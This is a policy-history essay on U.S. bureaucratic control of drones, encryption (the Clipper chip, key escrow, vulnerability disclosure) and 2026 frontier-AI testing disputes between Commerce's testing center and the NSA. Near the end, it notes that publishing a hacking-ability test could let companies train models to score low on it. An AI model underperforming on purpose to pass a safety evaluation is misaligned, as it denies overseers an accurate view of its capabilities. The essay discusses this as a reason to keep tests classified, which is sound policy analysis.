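Ehrhard's explanation is mostly practical. Planners had turned from Vietnam to a possible war with the Soviet Union in Europe, where the drones did not make sense. Each one needed a transport plane to launch it and a helicopter to catch it in mid-air. A drone unit that could fly about 18 missions a day would have cost $35.3 million a year to run, while a wing of 72 F-4 fighters cost $25 million and could fly hundreds. Air traffic agencies in Belgium and Germany doubted that they could let large drones share airspace with airliners. SALT II, the arms treaty Carter signed with the Soviet Union in 1979, also defined cruise missiles so broadly that a drone tested with ordinary bombs would have counted against the American limit on nuclear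 cruise missiles.

Ehrhard adds that drones never won supporters at every level of the service, from the flight line to the chief of staff. Two successive chiefs backed them, but only a few senior officials and specialized crews had known about the secret programs. He also searched for cases of pilots obstructing drones out of attachment to their way of life, the so-called white scarf syndrome, and found "none of any consequence".

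His own evidence is a little less clear than that, since the fighter commander who wanted no part of drones was an obstacle for a time. One would also expect identity to work usually through a lack of support. A program can lose its funding without pilots sabotaging it if nobody defends it when money is short.

This seems to have happened to the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System, a stealthy drone that the NRO, the CIA and the Air Force developed in the 1980s. It was designed to circle for up to 40 hours and track Soviet mobile missiles. The Milstar satellite system would relay the drone's data, and the B-2 bomber would attack. When the Cold War ended, all three programs lost their main purpose. The Air Force's bomber and space communities saved their programs by finding new arguments for them. The Air Force stopped paying for the drone, and intelligence officials ended it in December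 1992.

Ehrhard calls the drone a misfit, sponsored by a satellite agency for a service run by combat pilots. Its reported price of more than $1 billion per aircraft would have been a good reason to cancel it anyway. Each agency had added its own requirements until, in the program manager's words, the drone had to do "everything but milk the cow". Air Force officials reportedly insisted that the prototype carry a pilot because they distrusted an aircraft that flew itself.

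### The Predator finds a home

The Predator, the drone that finally succeeded, was developed outside the Air Force. Abraham Karem, an Israeli engineer, designed its ancestor, Amber, for DARPA with backing from the Navy and the CIA. In 1988 Amber stayed in the air for almost 40 hours. But Congress had frozen drone money while it moved the services' programs into a joint office, and the Navy lost interest. Karem's company nearly went bankrupt, and a larger contractor bought the designs. The CIA used one descendant of Amber over Bosnia. The Predator, a larger descendant, first flew in July 1994 under the joint office, which the Navy led.

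According to *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011), General Ronald Fogleman learned soon after becoming the Air Force's chief of staff in October 1994 that the Secretary of Defense's staff wanted a service to take over the Predator. Fogleman recalled that the Army wanted it but wasn't "passionate about it", and that the Air Force had hardly looked at it. The Predator was an unlikely aircraft for a fighter pilot to want, since it weighed less than a small car, had a four-cylinder engine and cruised at 80 knots.

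In Vietnam, Fogleman had led reconnaissance jets to their targets, and the last of those jets were about to retire. In July 1995 he created a Predator squadron before anyone had given the Air Force the aircraft, and he gave it the number of a reconnaissance unit he had flown with. In April 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry put the Air Force in charge of operating the Predator but left its development and purchase with the Navy. Fogleman kept pushing for control of those too, with help from Representative Jerry Lewis, one of the drone's strongest supporters in Congress, and the Air Force had full control by 1998.

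An aviator's view of his service's purpose had helped the Predator, but it might not have if the drone had been introduced to replace fighters.

### Who could stop an armed drone

Until 2001 American forces used the Predator almost entirely for surveillance. In 1996 Representative Curt Weldon proposed $10 million to test precision weapons on drones, and the Pentagon opposed it. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, Big Safari needed less than three weeks to fit and fly a laser that let the Predator mark targets for other aircraft. When the drones came home, Air Combat Command, the successor to Tactical Air Command, removed the lasers and stored them because they were not an official requirement. Its new commander, General John Jumper, had suggested the laser and was furious. The staff who stored the lasers were following a routine, as Allison's account of organizations would predict, and need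 not have disliked drones.

In June 2000 Jumper ordered Big Safari to arm the Predator with the Hellfire, a 100-pound Army antitank missile. That same month Ehrhard finished a dissertation in which he questioned the Predator's future and argued that drones could not take over attack missions until they were as reliable as crewed aircraft. So people could doubt armed drones for reasons other than protecting pilots' jobs, and still be wrong. Whittle gives Jumper most of the credit, though he thinks the urgency probably came from the White House. President Clinton had been pressing for ways to capture or kill Osama bin Laden since al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998.

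Several offices could then limit what Jumper had ordered. Congressional leaders had to approve the project as a "new start", because earlier budget documents had not mentioned it. In August, lawyers at Air Force Materiel Command forbade hands-on work until that approval came, which stopped the team for ten days.

The strongest veto belonged to a Pentagon committee that checks new weapons against arms control treaties. The INF treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from about 310 to 3,410 miles, and its definition of a cruise missile could cover an armed drone. Until the committee ruled, engineers could not attach a missile to a complete Predator, so they took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and tested the wiring there. They then waited nine and a half weeks until the committee decided in December that an armed Predator was not a cruise missile.

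These reviewers asked whether Congress had approved the money and whether the weapon broke a treaty. None of them had the job of asking whom the aircraft might kill, or on whose authority. Senior officials in the new Bush administration had to decide that, and on September 4, 2001, they were still divided over whether the CIA could legally use an armed drone. Al-Qaeda attacked the United States a week later. On October 7, a crew at a control station in the CIA's parking lot in Virginia fired the Predator's first missile in combat, at a target in Afghanistan.

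The treaty negotiators of the 1980s had the longest-lasting influence over armed drones. Some Pentagon officials had wanted the INF treaty to ban only nuclear-armed missiles, so that future armed drones would remain possible, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to a total ban because it was easier to verify. No service had an armed drone to lose at the time, so the limit was easy to accept. If the negotiators had waited until the Predator existed, they would have faced a service that backed it. Thirteen years after the signing, the treaty could still hold up a project that a four-star general badly wanted, because work could not go ahead until someone approved it. The United States left the treaty in 2019, so it no longer limits armed drones.

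### Gates pushes, and the Navy buys a tanker

Robert Gates, Defense Secretary from 2006, said in 2008 that the military had more than 5,000 drones, 25 times as many as in 2001. He still thought the Air Force was too slow. In a speech at its Air War College that year, he said getting more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan had been like pulling teeth. He also recalled that in 1992, when he ran the CIA, the Air Force would not share the cost of "a vehicle without a pilot".

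The preface to Ehrhard's study suggests that Gates may have been remembering the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System. If so, the Air Force had refused a share in one of the most expensive aircraft ever planned, just as the aircraft's main target was disappearing. Gates had a stronger case about 2008, when he had two wars to supply. Two months after the speech, he removed the Air Force's civilian head and its chief of staff, citing lapses in the handling of nuclear weapons.

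Gates got more drones into the air, but he may not have changed what the Air Force wanted to build. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said at a Hoover Institution event in March 2025 that the service had gone almost twenty years without a new drone program of record after the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor. The gap ended with the collaborative combat aircraft, a drone that flies as a wingman to crewed fighters.

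The Navy went less far. It dropped the experimental X-47B, even though the drone had landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013. It then changed its plan for a later carrier drone from one that would find and strike targets to one that refuels other aircraft. According to Horowitz, the Navy had still never had a program of record for an armed drone.

Organizational identity predicts the choice of a tanker over a strike drone well, since a tanker helps crewed jets fly farther while a strike drone would compete with them. But refueling is also easier to automate than attacking a defended target. Rhodes also found that an admiral's own specialty did not predict what the Navy bought, which is another reason to doubt that a few aviators simply protected their friends.

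### Identity and belief

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald ask why the United States bought expensive, remotely piloted aircraft that can loiter for hours, and few of the cheap drones now used in large numbers over Ukraine. Their main answer is service identity, meaning how each service sees itself and expects to fight. The book also counts mines, torpedoes and missiles as unmanned weapons.

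Identity often gives little guidance about a new technology, so Schneider and Macdonald add two beliefs to their explanation. One is that technology changes war in sudden leaps. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment, taught this view to officers and academics who later gained influence. The other, which a generation of officers took from Vietnam, is that the public will abandon a war if too many Americans die. Macdonald said this second belief was harder to dislodge because it came from officers' own experience rather than from reading. Drones fit it very well because a crew in Nevada can watch a house in Afghanistan all day.

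Schneider's argument leads her to expect that the Air Force will prefer drones that do what its fighters do, and that the Navy will be the hardest service to change. She thinks the Marine Corps will be the first to adopt cheap drones in large numbers, because Marines pride themselves on being the best at any mission and are less attached to a particular machine. However, the Navy controls much of their budget, which may hold them back. Horowitz, who had recently worked on these programs, said this matched his experience.

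In a review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Wes Hutto finds its account of causes ambiguous. The book gives a large role to champions who sell an idea inside the Pentagon, but they succeed only when a war gives them an opening, so the wars may be the main cause. Hutto also highlights the book's explanation that the Air Force, though run by fighter pilots, eagerly took on drone missions because it felt insecure as an independent service.

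Ehrhard interprets much the same behavior as enthusiasm for new technology. Ehrhard also lists LeMay among the generals who nurtured intercontinental missiles, while Schneider says LeMay was "not a huge fan".

The book's largest gap is that it barely covers the CIA, a useful comparison because fighter pilots do not run it. If identity were the main obstacle to drones, CIA officials should have been consistently keener on them than Air Force generals, and they were not. In 1962 they turned down the D-21, a drone meant to fly over China at four times the speed of sound. An Air Force general at the NRO found the first $500,000 for it, and the CIA joined a year later.

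In 2000 CIA officials resisted sending unarmed Predators to look for bin Laden, partly because they did not want to help pay. A few months later the head of the agency's Counterterrorism Center was pressing the Air Force to speed up work on the armed version. So some of the Air Force's resistance to drones that looks like pilots' prejudice may have been the reluctance any agency has to pay for something before it works.

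### From remote control to autonomy

The Predator changed the pilot's job less than its appearance suggests. Thomas Cassidy, a former Navy fighter pilot and the president of the company that built it, wanted it to "act like an airplane" with a pilot involved, and Air Force crews flew it from the ground much as they would have flown from a cockpit. A drone that chooses its own route or target leaves a pilot much less to do, so autonomy may challenge pilots' identity more than remote control did.

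Steckler, the former Army aviator, lists culture as only one of eight barriers to autonomous drones, alongside others such as technical limits, weak manufacturing, politics and testing. His best example of a cultural barrier is one he saw firsthand. In 2006 in Iraq, an Army task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and its aviation commander said the share of successful missions rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The task force treated drones as combat power in their own right and kept changing its equipment and methods.

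In 2014 the Army began putting Apache helicopters and an older drone, the Shadow, under one command, with the drone supporting the helicopter. One officer described the goal as moving drone operators toward a "gun pilot mentality". The Shadow took too long to launch and could not handle wind and rain that the Apache could. Infantry units had valued the Shadow for reconnaissance, but a former operator said that aviation units saw it as "just a liability". In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center rejected a larger role for drones, warning that "you start taking away from manned platforms". The Army nonetheless kept the pairing until 2025.

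Steckler concludes from this that the military resists a new method at first, then sticks to it too long once it has adopted it. Essence explains the form of the Army's program better than plain conservatism does, since the program made room for drones only as assistants to helicopter pilots. Conservatism would explain the resistance, but an Army that merely disliked change would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on pairing drones with helicopters.

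The services' recent choices mostly fit the same pattern. Most of the drones the Replicator program delivered by its 2025 deadline were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while many of the expendable drones used in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's cheap Shahed attack drone, is an exception. A tiny company won a $30 million contract for it in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using it in combat against Iran less than a year later. War had also overcome service preferences in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

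Formal limits on autonomous drones now rest mostly on Pentagon policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Steckler calls that policy loose by design. Troops can also informally refuse to use a drone. Some Army units left their Shadows at home when they deployed because they had better aircraft in the country. A soldier in Ukraine told Steckler about faulty drones, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That protects soldiers from a drone that won't fly or loses its signal, but it offers much less protection against one that flies well and picks the wrong target, because the unit that launched it may never find out.

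## Jurisdiction: the struggle over who controls encryption

In the 1980s and 1990s, agencies fought over who had the right to make decisions about encryption, whereas the fights over drones were largely about what each service was for. An agency's recognized authority over a subject is called its jurisdiction, or "turf." An agency that has jurisdiction writes the rules and gets the money to enforce them, and other agencies have to ask its permission.

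Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. The same program can protect a bank transfer or a foreign army's orders. The Commerce Department could therefore claim authority over encryption because it was a commercial product, the State Department because it was a munition, and the FBI because it obstructed wiretaps. All three descriptions were accurate, and there was no technical basis for deciding which agency's claim came first. Tanks cause fewer such disputes because only armies use them.

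The National Security Agency (NSA) had the same conflict internally, because it both breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's communications. Strong encryption in ordinary products makes the codebreaking harder and the protection easier.

### Congress divides the work, and the agencies divide it again

In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that put the NSA in charge of all government computer systems with "sensitive but unclassified" information. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, wrote in an internal memorandum that the agency had "engineered" the directive. EPIC, the privacy group that obtained the memorandum, quotes it in *Computer Security Act of 1987*. A second directive, from National Security Adviser John Poindexter, extended the NSA's authority to computers outside the government.

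Congress objected to the NSA, a military intelligence agency, controlling unclassified information. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made a Commerce Department bureau, which soon became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responsible for security standards for civilian federal systems, with technical advice from the NSA. The President could overrule a standard but could not delegate that power, and had to notify two congressional committees and publish a notice when using it.

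In 1989 NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how they would carry out the act. Congress's auditors thought it returned to the NSA much of the authority the act had removed. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told a House subcommittee that the NSA seemed to have gained more than a consultant's role.

The memorandum set up a working group of six, three from each agency, to review technical security methods before NIST made them public. If the two sides could not agree within 60 days, either could take the matter to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and from there it could go to the President. Neither agency was to act until the issue was resolved.

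That last provision favored the NSA, because an agency that preferred no standard could get its way for a long time by disagreeing, as the lawyers could in the hypothetical drone negotiation when the default was the existing rule. The act let Commerce issue a standard unless the President openly stopped it, but the memorandum let the NSA ask the President to stop a standard before it existed, without any notice to Congress.

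NIST replied that the working group would only review new research projects. Socolar answered that the NSA could still delay projects NIST wanted, and that Commerce would then have to appeal to the President. The memorandum also listed research duties for the NSA but none for NIST, and it required NIST to accept the NSA's ratings of secure systems without checking them. Socolar acknowledged that the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce, who might still take firm control.

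Congress could assign the decision to NIST by law, but most of the government's cryptographers still worked at the NSA, which is presumably why NIST had agreed to all this.

Later events mostly bore out the auditors' warning. According to EPIC, the working group produced two of the most disputed standards of the 1990s, the Digital Signature Standard and the Clipper chip. NIST proposed the Digital Signature Standard in 1991, using an algorithm from the NSA. The standard let people sign documents electronically but not encrypt them, while the RSA method that many companies already used could do both.

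### How key escrow worked

By the early 1990s the FBI feared that criminals would soon encrypt their phone calls. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* cites a classified 1992 FBI report that called for encryption strong enough to stop adversaries but open to police in real time, and for a ban on all other encryption. The Clinton administration responded in April 1993 with a plan to offer the public strong encryption while the government kept copies of the keys. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's general counsel, recalls Vice President Gore praising the idea because it avoided the unsatisfying compromises of every other option.

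The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key between NIST and the Treasury Department so that neither could listen to calls alone.

To see how the split worked, suppose the permanent key is 1011. One agency holds a random number, 0110. The other holds 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ and a 0 elsewhere. Anyone with both numbers can recover the key by comparing them in the same way. Either number alone reveals nothing about the key, because any key could have produced it. The real keys had 80 binary digits.

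A wiretap would have gone as follows:

1. Two phones agreed on a new key for the call, and the chips encrypted the conversation with it.
2. The sending chip also transmitted a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block held the call's key, locked with the chip's permanent key, along with the serial number and a checksum for detecting errors. A key common to all the chips locked the whole block.
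3. Agents recorded the call, opened the block with the common key and read the serial number.
4. With proof of legal authority, they collected the two halves of the permanent key, put them together, recovered the call's key and listened.

The receiving chip would not decrypt a call that arrived without a valid block, which kept users from leaving it out. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way around this. The chip checked a block only by its 16-bit checksum, which had just 65,536 possible values, so someone could feed random blocks to a chip until one passed. That took about 65,536 tries on average, or about 42 minutes at 38 thousandths of a second per try. The other person's chip would then accept the call, but agents who opened the block would find nonsense.

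Few people would wait 42 minutes to start a phone call, but they might wait that long to protect a file or an email, and the government planned similar chips for computers. A careful criminal could also defeat Clipper by first encrypting a message with other software. But Blaze had shown that the safeguard failed in a way its designers had not noticed, or at least had not announced.

The year before, the government had invited five outside cryptographers to examine Skipjack under secrecy rules, and they reported no weakness in it. The flaw Blaze found was in the access block, which their report did not cover. He found it without seeing the secret cipher, because he could get a device and experiment with it.

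Later proposals replaced the chip with software and put private companies in charge of the keys, which made Blaze's finding less relevant. In a May 1997 report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an industry-funded group, leading cryptographers therefore attacked the general idea of storing keys. They warned that any such system would make communications less secure and much more expensive, and that nobody knew how to build one on the scale needed. Jim Dempsey, who worked at the center, told Jarvis and Martin that after the report the government could no longer ask people to trust that it knew what it was doing.

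### Licenses as leverage

The government had no law against using encryption within the country, so it relied on export rules. The State Department licensed encryption software as a munition and generally allowed companies to export only keys of up to 40 bits. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions, so they sold the weak one everywhere. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and in January 1997 a graduate student used a network of university computers to find the right one in three and a half hours.

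Each extra binary digit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-digit key takes 65,536 times as much searching as a 40-digit one. In October 1996 Vice President Gore offered to let companies export 56-digit encryption for two years if they promised to build products that would let police recover the keys. Export licenses would last six months at a time, and companies that made too little progress could lose them. Eleven companies, including IBM, Apple and RSA, formed an alliance to develop such products, and it grew to more than fifty members. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSADSI and lobbied hard against the controls, joined because he thought the approach would at least let companies sell what governments allowed.

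On November 15, 1996, President Clinton moved licensing of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. This was formally a large loss of jurisdiction for the national security agencies, but the Defense Department kept reviewing applications, and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, gained a vote.

Two court cases show how little changed at first when control of encryption exports moved from the State Department to Commerce. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish encryption code, and in 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that code was speech and that the State Department's rules were unconstitutional. After Commerce took over, the same judge found the new rules "even less friendly to speech". Phil Karn, an engineer, asked to export a diskette of code that anyone could already buy abroad in a printed book. The State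 Department refused, and in November 1997 Commerce did too.

But the change moved the argument to a department that companies were used to lobbying. In 1998 a presidential advisory subcommittee on encryption exports reported that the controls were costing American companies sales and had helped competitors in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel.

The administration dropped most of its demands for key recovery in September 1998. A year later it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. The administration promised the FBI a center to help it cope with encrypted evidence.

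### Why the government gave up

Jarvis and Martin tried to find out which of four pressures ended key escrow: public knowledge of cryptography, lawsuits, Congress, or companies' fear of losing foreign sales. They asked 55 people involved in the policy for interviews, and just over a fifth agreed. They concluded that the companies' argument about foreign sales was decisive.

Free encryption software affected policy less than its supporters believed. Phil Zimmermann's PGP gave anyone strong encryption from 1991, but it was very hard to use. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, said it had no effect on the policy. Baker recalled that the NSA would gladly have let small companies write encryption, because it expected them to make mistakes the agency could exploit. The agency worried about large companies such as Microsoft.

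In interviews, two former officials gave conflicting accounts of how much the lawsuits mattered. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, called the rulings the main reason the policy failed. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's interagency committee on encryption, said that nobody mentioned them in the briefings for senior officials. The Justice Department reviewed those briefings while defending the policy in court, so the omission may reflect the department's influence more than the rulings' importance. An appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the White House gave up most of the export controls. The courts may have mattered more for that decision than for the end of key escrow.

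Congress passed none of the main encryption bills. In 1997 House committees approved contradictory versions of the Safety and Freedom Through Encryption Act. The Judiciary Committee wanted to relax export controls on encryption, while the Intelligence Committee rewrote the bill to require key recovery inside the United States. Each committee's position largely matched its jurisdiction.

A bill can influence an administration without passing. In July 1994 Representative Maria Cantwell, whose district included Microsoft, dropped a proposal to loosen export controls after Gore promised in a letter to look for alternatives to Clipper for computer networks. By 1999 more than half the House had cosponsored the bill to free encryption exports. Jarvis and Martin's interviewees did not treat Congress as a major cause, but former officials may underestimate the influence of a bill that never passed.

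The supply of foreign encryption products made the companies' case believable. A software trade association counted 143 of them in 1993, compared with 133 American ones. Key escrow also needed other governments to join, or customers would buy from countries without it. France supported the idea, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil liberties grounds, and the European Commission rejected it in October 1997.

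Still, nobody examined the companies' forecast closely. Baker suggested that products sold in Turkey could have kept their keys in Turkey, subject to Turkish courts. He thought the idea went nowhere partly because no one would believe a market study from the NSA. Bidzos remembers Clinton telling him at a fundraiser in 1997 that Bidzos had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, NSA and FBI were all urging caution. Bidzos has an interest in that story, but it is consistent with the timing, since Clinton took almost two more years to free exports.

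Jarvis and Martin's list leaves out the military's own need for secure commercial products. The Pentagon was buying more and more commercial software, and intruders broke into its unclassified networks in 1998. When the White House announced the new export policy in September 1999, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told reporters that the national security agencies had written its first draft. Officials who lose an argument sometimes claim they wanted the result, so his account deserves some skepticism. But it suggests that the NSA's protective role had come to matter more inside the Pentagon, while the FBI, which had no such role, remained the most reluctant.

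### Did the advocates win?

Mitch Kapor, a founder of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought cryptography "was going to happen" and that officials eventually realized they could not stop it. That is probably true of encryption in general, but it explains the timing less well, since the encryption program PGP was free for years and most people never used it.

Export controls kept weak encryption in everyday software for most of the decade. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys that companies had once built for export. The controls gave the agencies years of easier access but left other people with a security problem.

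The advocates had more influence over what replaced the controls. The government could have lifted the export controls and still required key recovery at home, as the House Intelligence Committee wanted. Technical critics had made that hard to defend by showing that stored keys were dangerous even if officials behaved perfectly. Baker thought that Silicon Valley and the privacy groups usually win together, but that the privacy groups are much less formidable alone. The critics gave the companies an argument that did not sound self-interested, and the companies got the government to listen to it.

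The NSA continued to influence civilian encryption standards even though NIST formally kept jurisdiction over them. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers soon noticed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output, which would expose the keys made from it. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it.

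### A seat for the defenders

Even after the NSA lost the fight over key escrow, it could read many messages by exploiting flaws in software. Each flaw it finds raises the old conflict between its two jobs. If the government tells the software's maker, the company can fix the flaw, which makes all users safer, including foreign targets. If the government keeps the flaw secret, it can use it, but so can anyone else who discovers it.

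The Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides whether the government discloses a software flaw or keeps it secret. The government set up the process in 2010, did not use it seriously until 2014, and published its charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw nobody has made public must submit it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day, and they have five working days to respond. If they disagree with the finder's recommendation, they discuss it, and a board of ten departments and agencies decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.

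Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security sit on the board with the CIA and the Defense Department. Under the charter, the board presumes that disclosing a flaw is usually best, and it must review each year any flaw it keeps secret. Defenders therefore vote on each case, whereas in the 1990s they had to win an argument about policy as a whole.

That vote covers only flaws that agencies submit, and the charter exempts some obtained under nondisclosure agreements. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of a gunman who had attacked an office party in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the flaw because it had not bought the technical details. The NSA, one of the main finders of flaws, also runs the secretariat.

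The process did not prevent the worst known failure. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw. In 2017, criminals and governments used the tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch before the attacks, but many organizations had not installed it.

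In its first public count, for fiscal year 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws, ten of which it had earlier decided to keep secret. The number it kept is not public, so the count is not enough to tell whether defenders usually win. The ten reversals suggest that the annual review is more than a formality.

AI could find more bugs than this procedure was designed to handle. Uren (2026) notes in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* that Mozilla fixed some 270 bugs in its Firefox browser with help from AI models, including Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking ability. Many of those bugs were probably too minor for an intelligence agency to want, but they all came from one browser.

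### Who tests frontier models

Mythos also restarted the dispute between Commerce and the intelligence agencies. The government's main civilian tester of AI models, part of NIST, opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in fall 2026. Early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results.

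On May 5, 2026, Commerce announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Days later the web page about them disappeared. The center's staff were told to take it down but not why, a source told Axios for *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had meanwhile proposed a testing center under the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce officials were resisting the plan. The Washington Post's sources called the dispute a "knife fight," according to Uren.

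Most of this comes from anonymous sources, who may have been using the press to help their side. Members of Congress did not divide neatly by party. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access, but that Commerce should have a role too (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026).

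President Trump's executive order of June 2 settled the main question in the NSA's favor, at least for hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. They must consult Commerce, through NIST, among others. The NSA's director then decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies may voluntarily show those models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory license.

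NIST has a smaller formal role under the order than it had under the memorandum that worried the auditors in 1989. The memorandum gave NIST half the seats in the working group and a right of appeal. The order lists the officials the NSA's director should consult before deciding that a model is covered, and none of them is from Commerce.

Cairncross was also among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The order was also a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worried about what Mythos could do to banks. Bessent and Cairncross soon disagreed about the response to AI, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

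Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on June 26 to let the center publish again and work with the NSA. In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he emphasized that the center's public tests had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The argument was shrewd because it gave people who cared little about safety testing a reason to defend the center. In the 1990s, the companies' talk of lost exports had similarly given people who cared little about privacy a reason to defend it.

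The administration finished the voluntary framework on August 3 but did not release it, according to Wang (2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted access to "all" models but would not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

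The two sides do cooperate. In October, the NSA and NIST's center issued joint guidance on handling AI incidents, according to an NSA announcement (2026). NIST's center also kept a role outside hacking. That month the company Scale AI published a test of chemical risks it had developed with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Uren had argued in May for something like this division because the NSA knows much more about hacking than about biological or chemical weapons.

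But the center is weak. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It had no permanent director in November. Two former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some people think being closer to the President could bring the center money and attention. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

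A president has again given the NSA the leading role over a technology that civilians also use and left the standards agency to advise. This time, the documents show that the White House and the Treasury pushed for the decision, but not that the NSA engineered it. Congress also has no equivalent of the 1987 act to enforce, because the bills that would require testing before release had not passed when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them in July.

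The companies' interests are different too. Software firms fought the NSA for years because export controls lost them foreign customers. A voluntary 30-day review burdens an AI company much less, and OpenAI has asked for more money for the Commerce center without attacking the NSA's role. That could change if the review becomes compulsory in practice. In 2026 the government required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

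The foreign supply argument has also returned. David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, said in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so the government should focus on strengthening American computer systems. If Sacks is right, early access to American models gives defenders only a short head start.

Secrecy may be the closest parallel to Clipper. Classifying a test of hacking ability makes sense because a published one could guide attackers to the most useful models and let companies train their models to score low. But outsiders cannot check a test they have never seen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that research centers that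 already have Pentagon contracts and security clearances act as assessors. This would help, but the cryptographers who examined Skipjack also had access to classified material, and the flaw was in a part of the system that their report did not cover. Assessors would therefore need to see the threshold and the testing procedure as well as the questions.

The order also does not specify what happens to flaws the NSA finds while testing a borrowed model. It sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and others, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, but does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that discovers a flaw with a model's help would ordinarily have to submit it to that process. But the process makes exceptions for nondisclosure agreements, and companies share their models under nondisclosure terms. Those terms presumably protect the model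 rather than whatever the NSA finds with it, but outsiders cannot check this because the framework is secret.

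## Control of money and reporting lines: the Pentagon's central AI office

The leaders of the Pentagon's central AI office have had a broad mandate over military AI since 2018, but for years they had few ways to make the rest of the department follow them. The NSA, by contrast, kept much of its influence over encryption after Congress gave the job to another agency, because most of the government's cryptographers still worked there.

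A central AI office gets its power from the person its head reports to, its own budget, and any rule that makes others use its products. Suppose the office wants maintenance records that the Air Force would rather keep. If the head of the office reports to the deputy secretary, who runs the department day to day, the deputy can order the Air Force to hand them over. If the head reports to an under secretary, the under secretary must first decide whether the records are worth a dispute with the Air Force, whose help may matter more on another project.

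An office can get a product adopted without an order by paying for it. If it buys the first ten thousand licenses, it doesn't have to convince a skeptical general to buy them. This is roughly how the National Reconnaissance Office got drones into the Air Force. A rule that everyone must use a product goes further, but people can comply by logging in once and going back to their old software.

### A senior office without a charter

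The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 under its chief information officer, who is responsible for its computer networks. The center was supposed to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). It also ran its own projects, including ones for disaster relief and for predicting when equipment will need repair. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, had led Project Maven, the military's best-known AI project, but Maven stayed under the control of the under secretary for intelligence.

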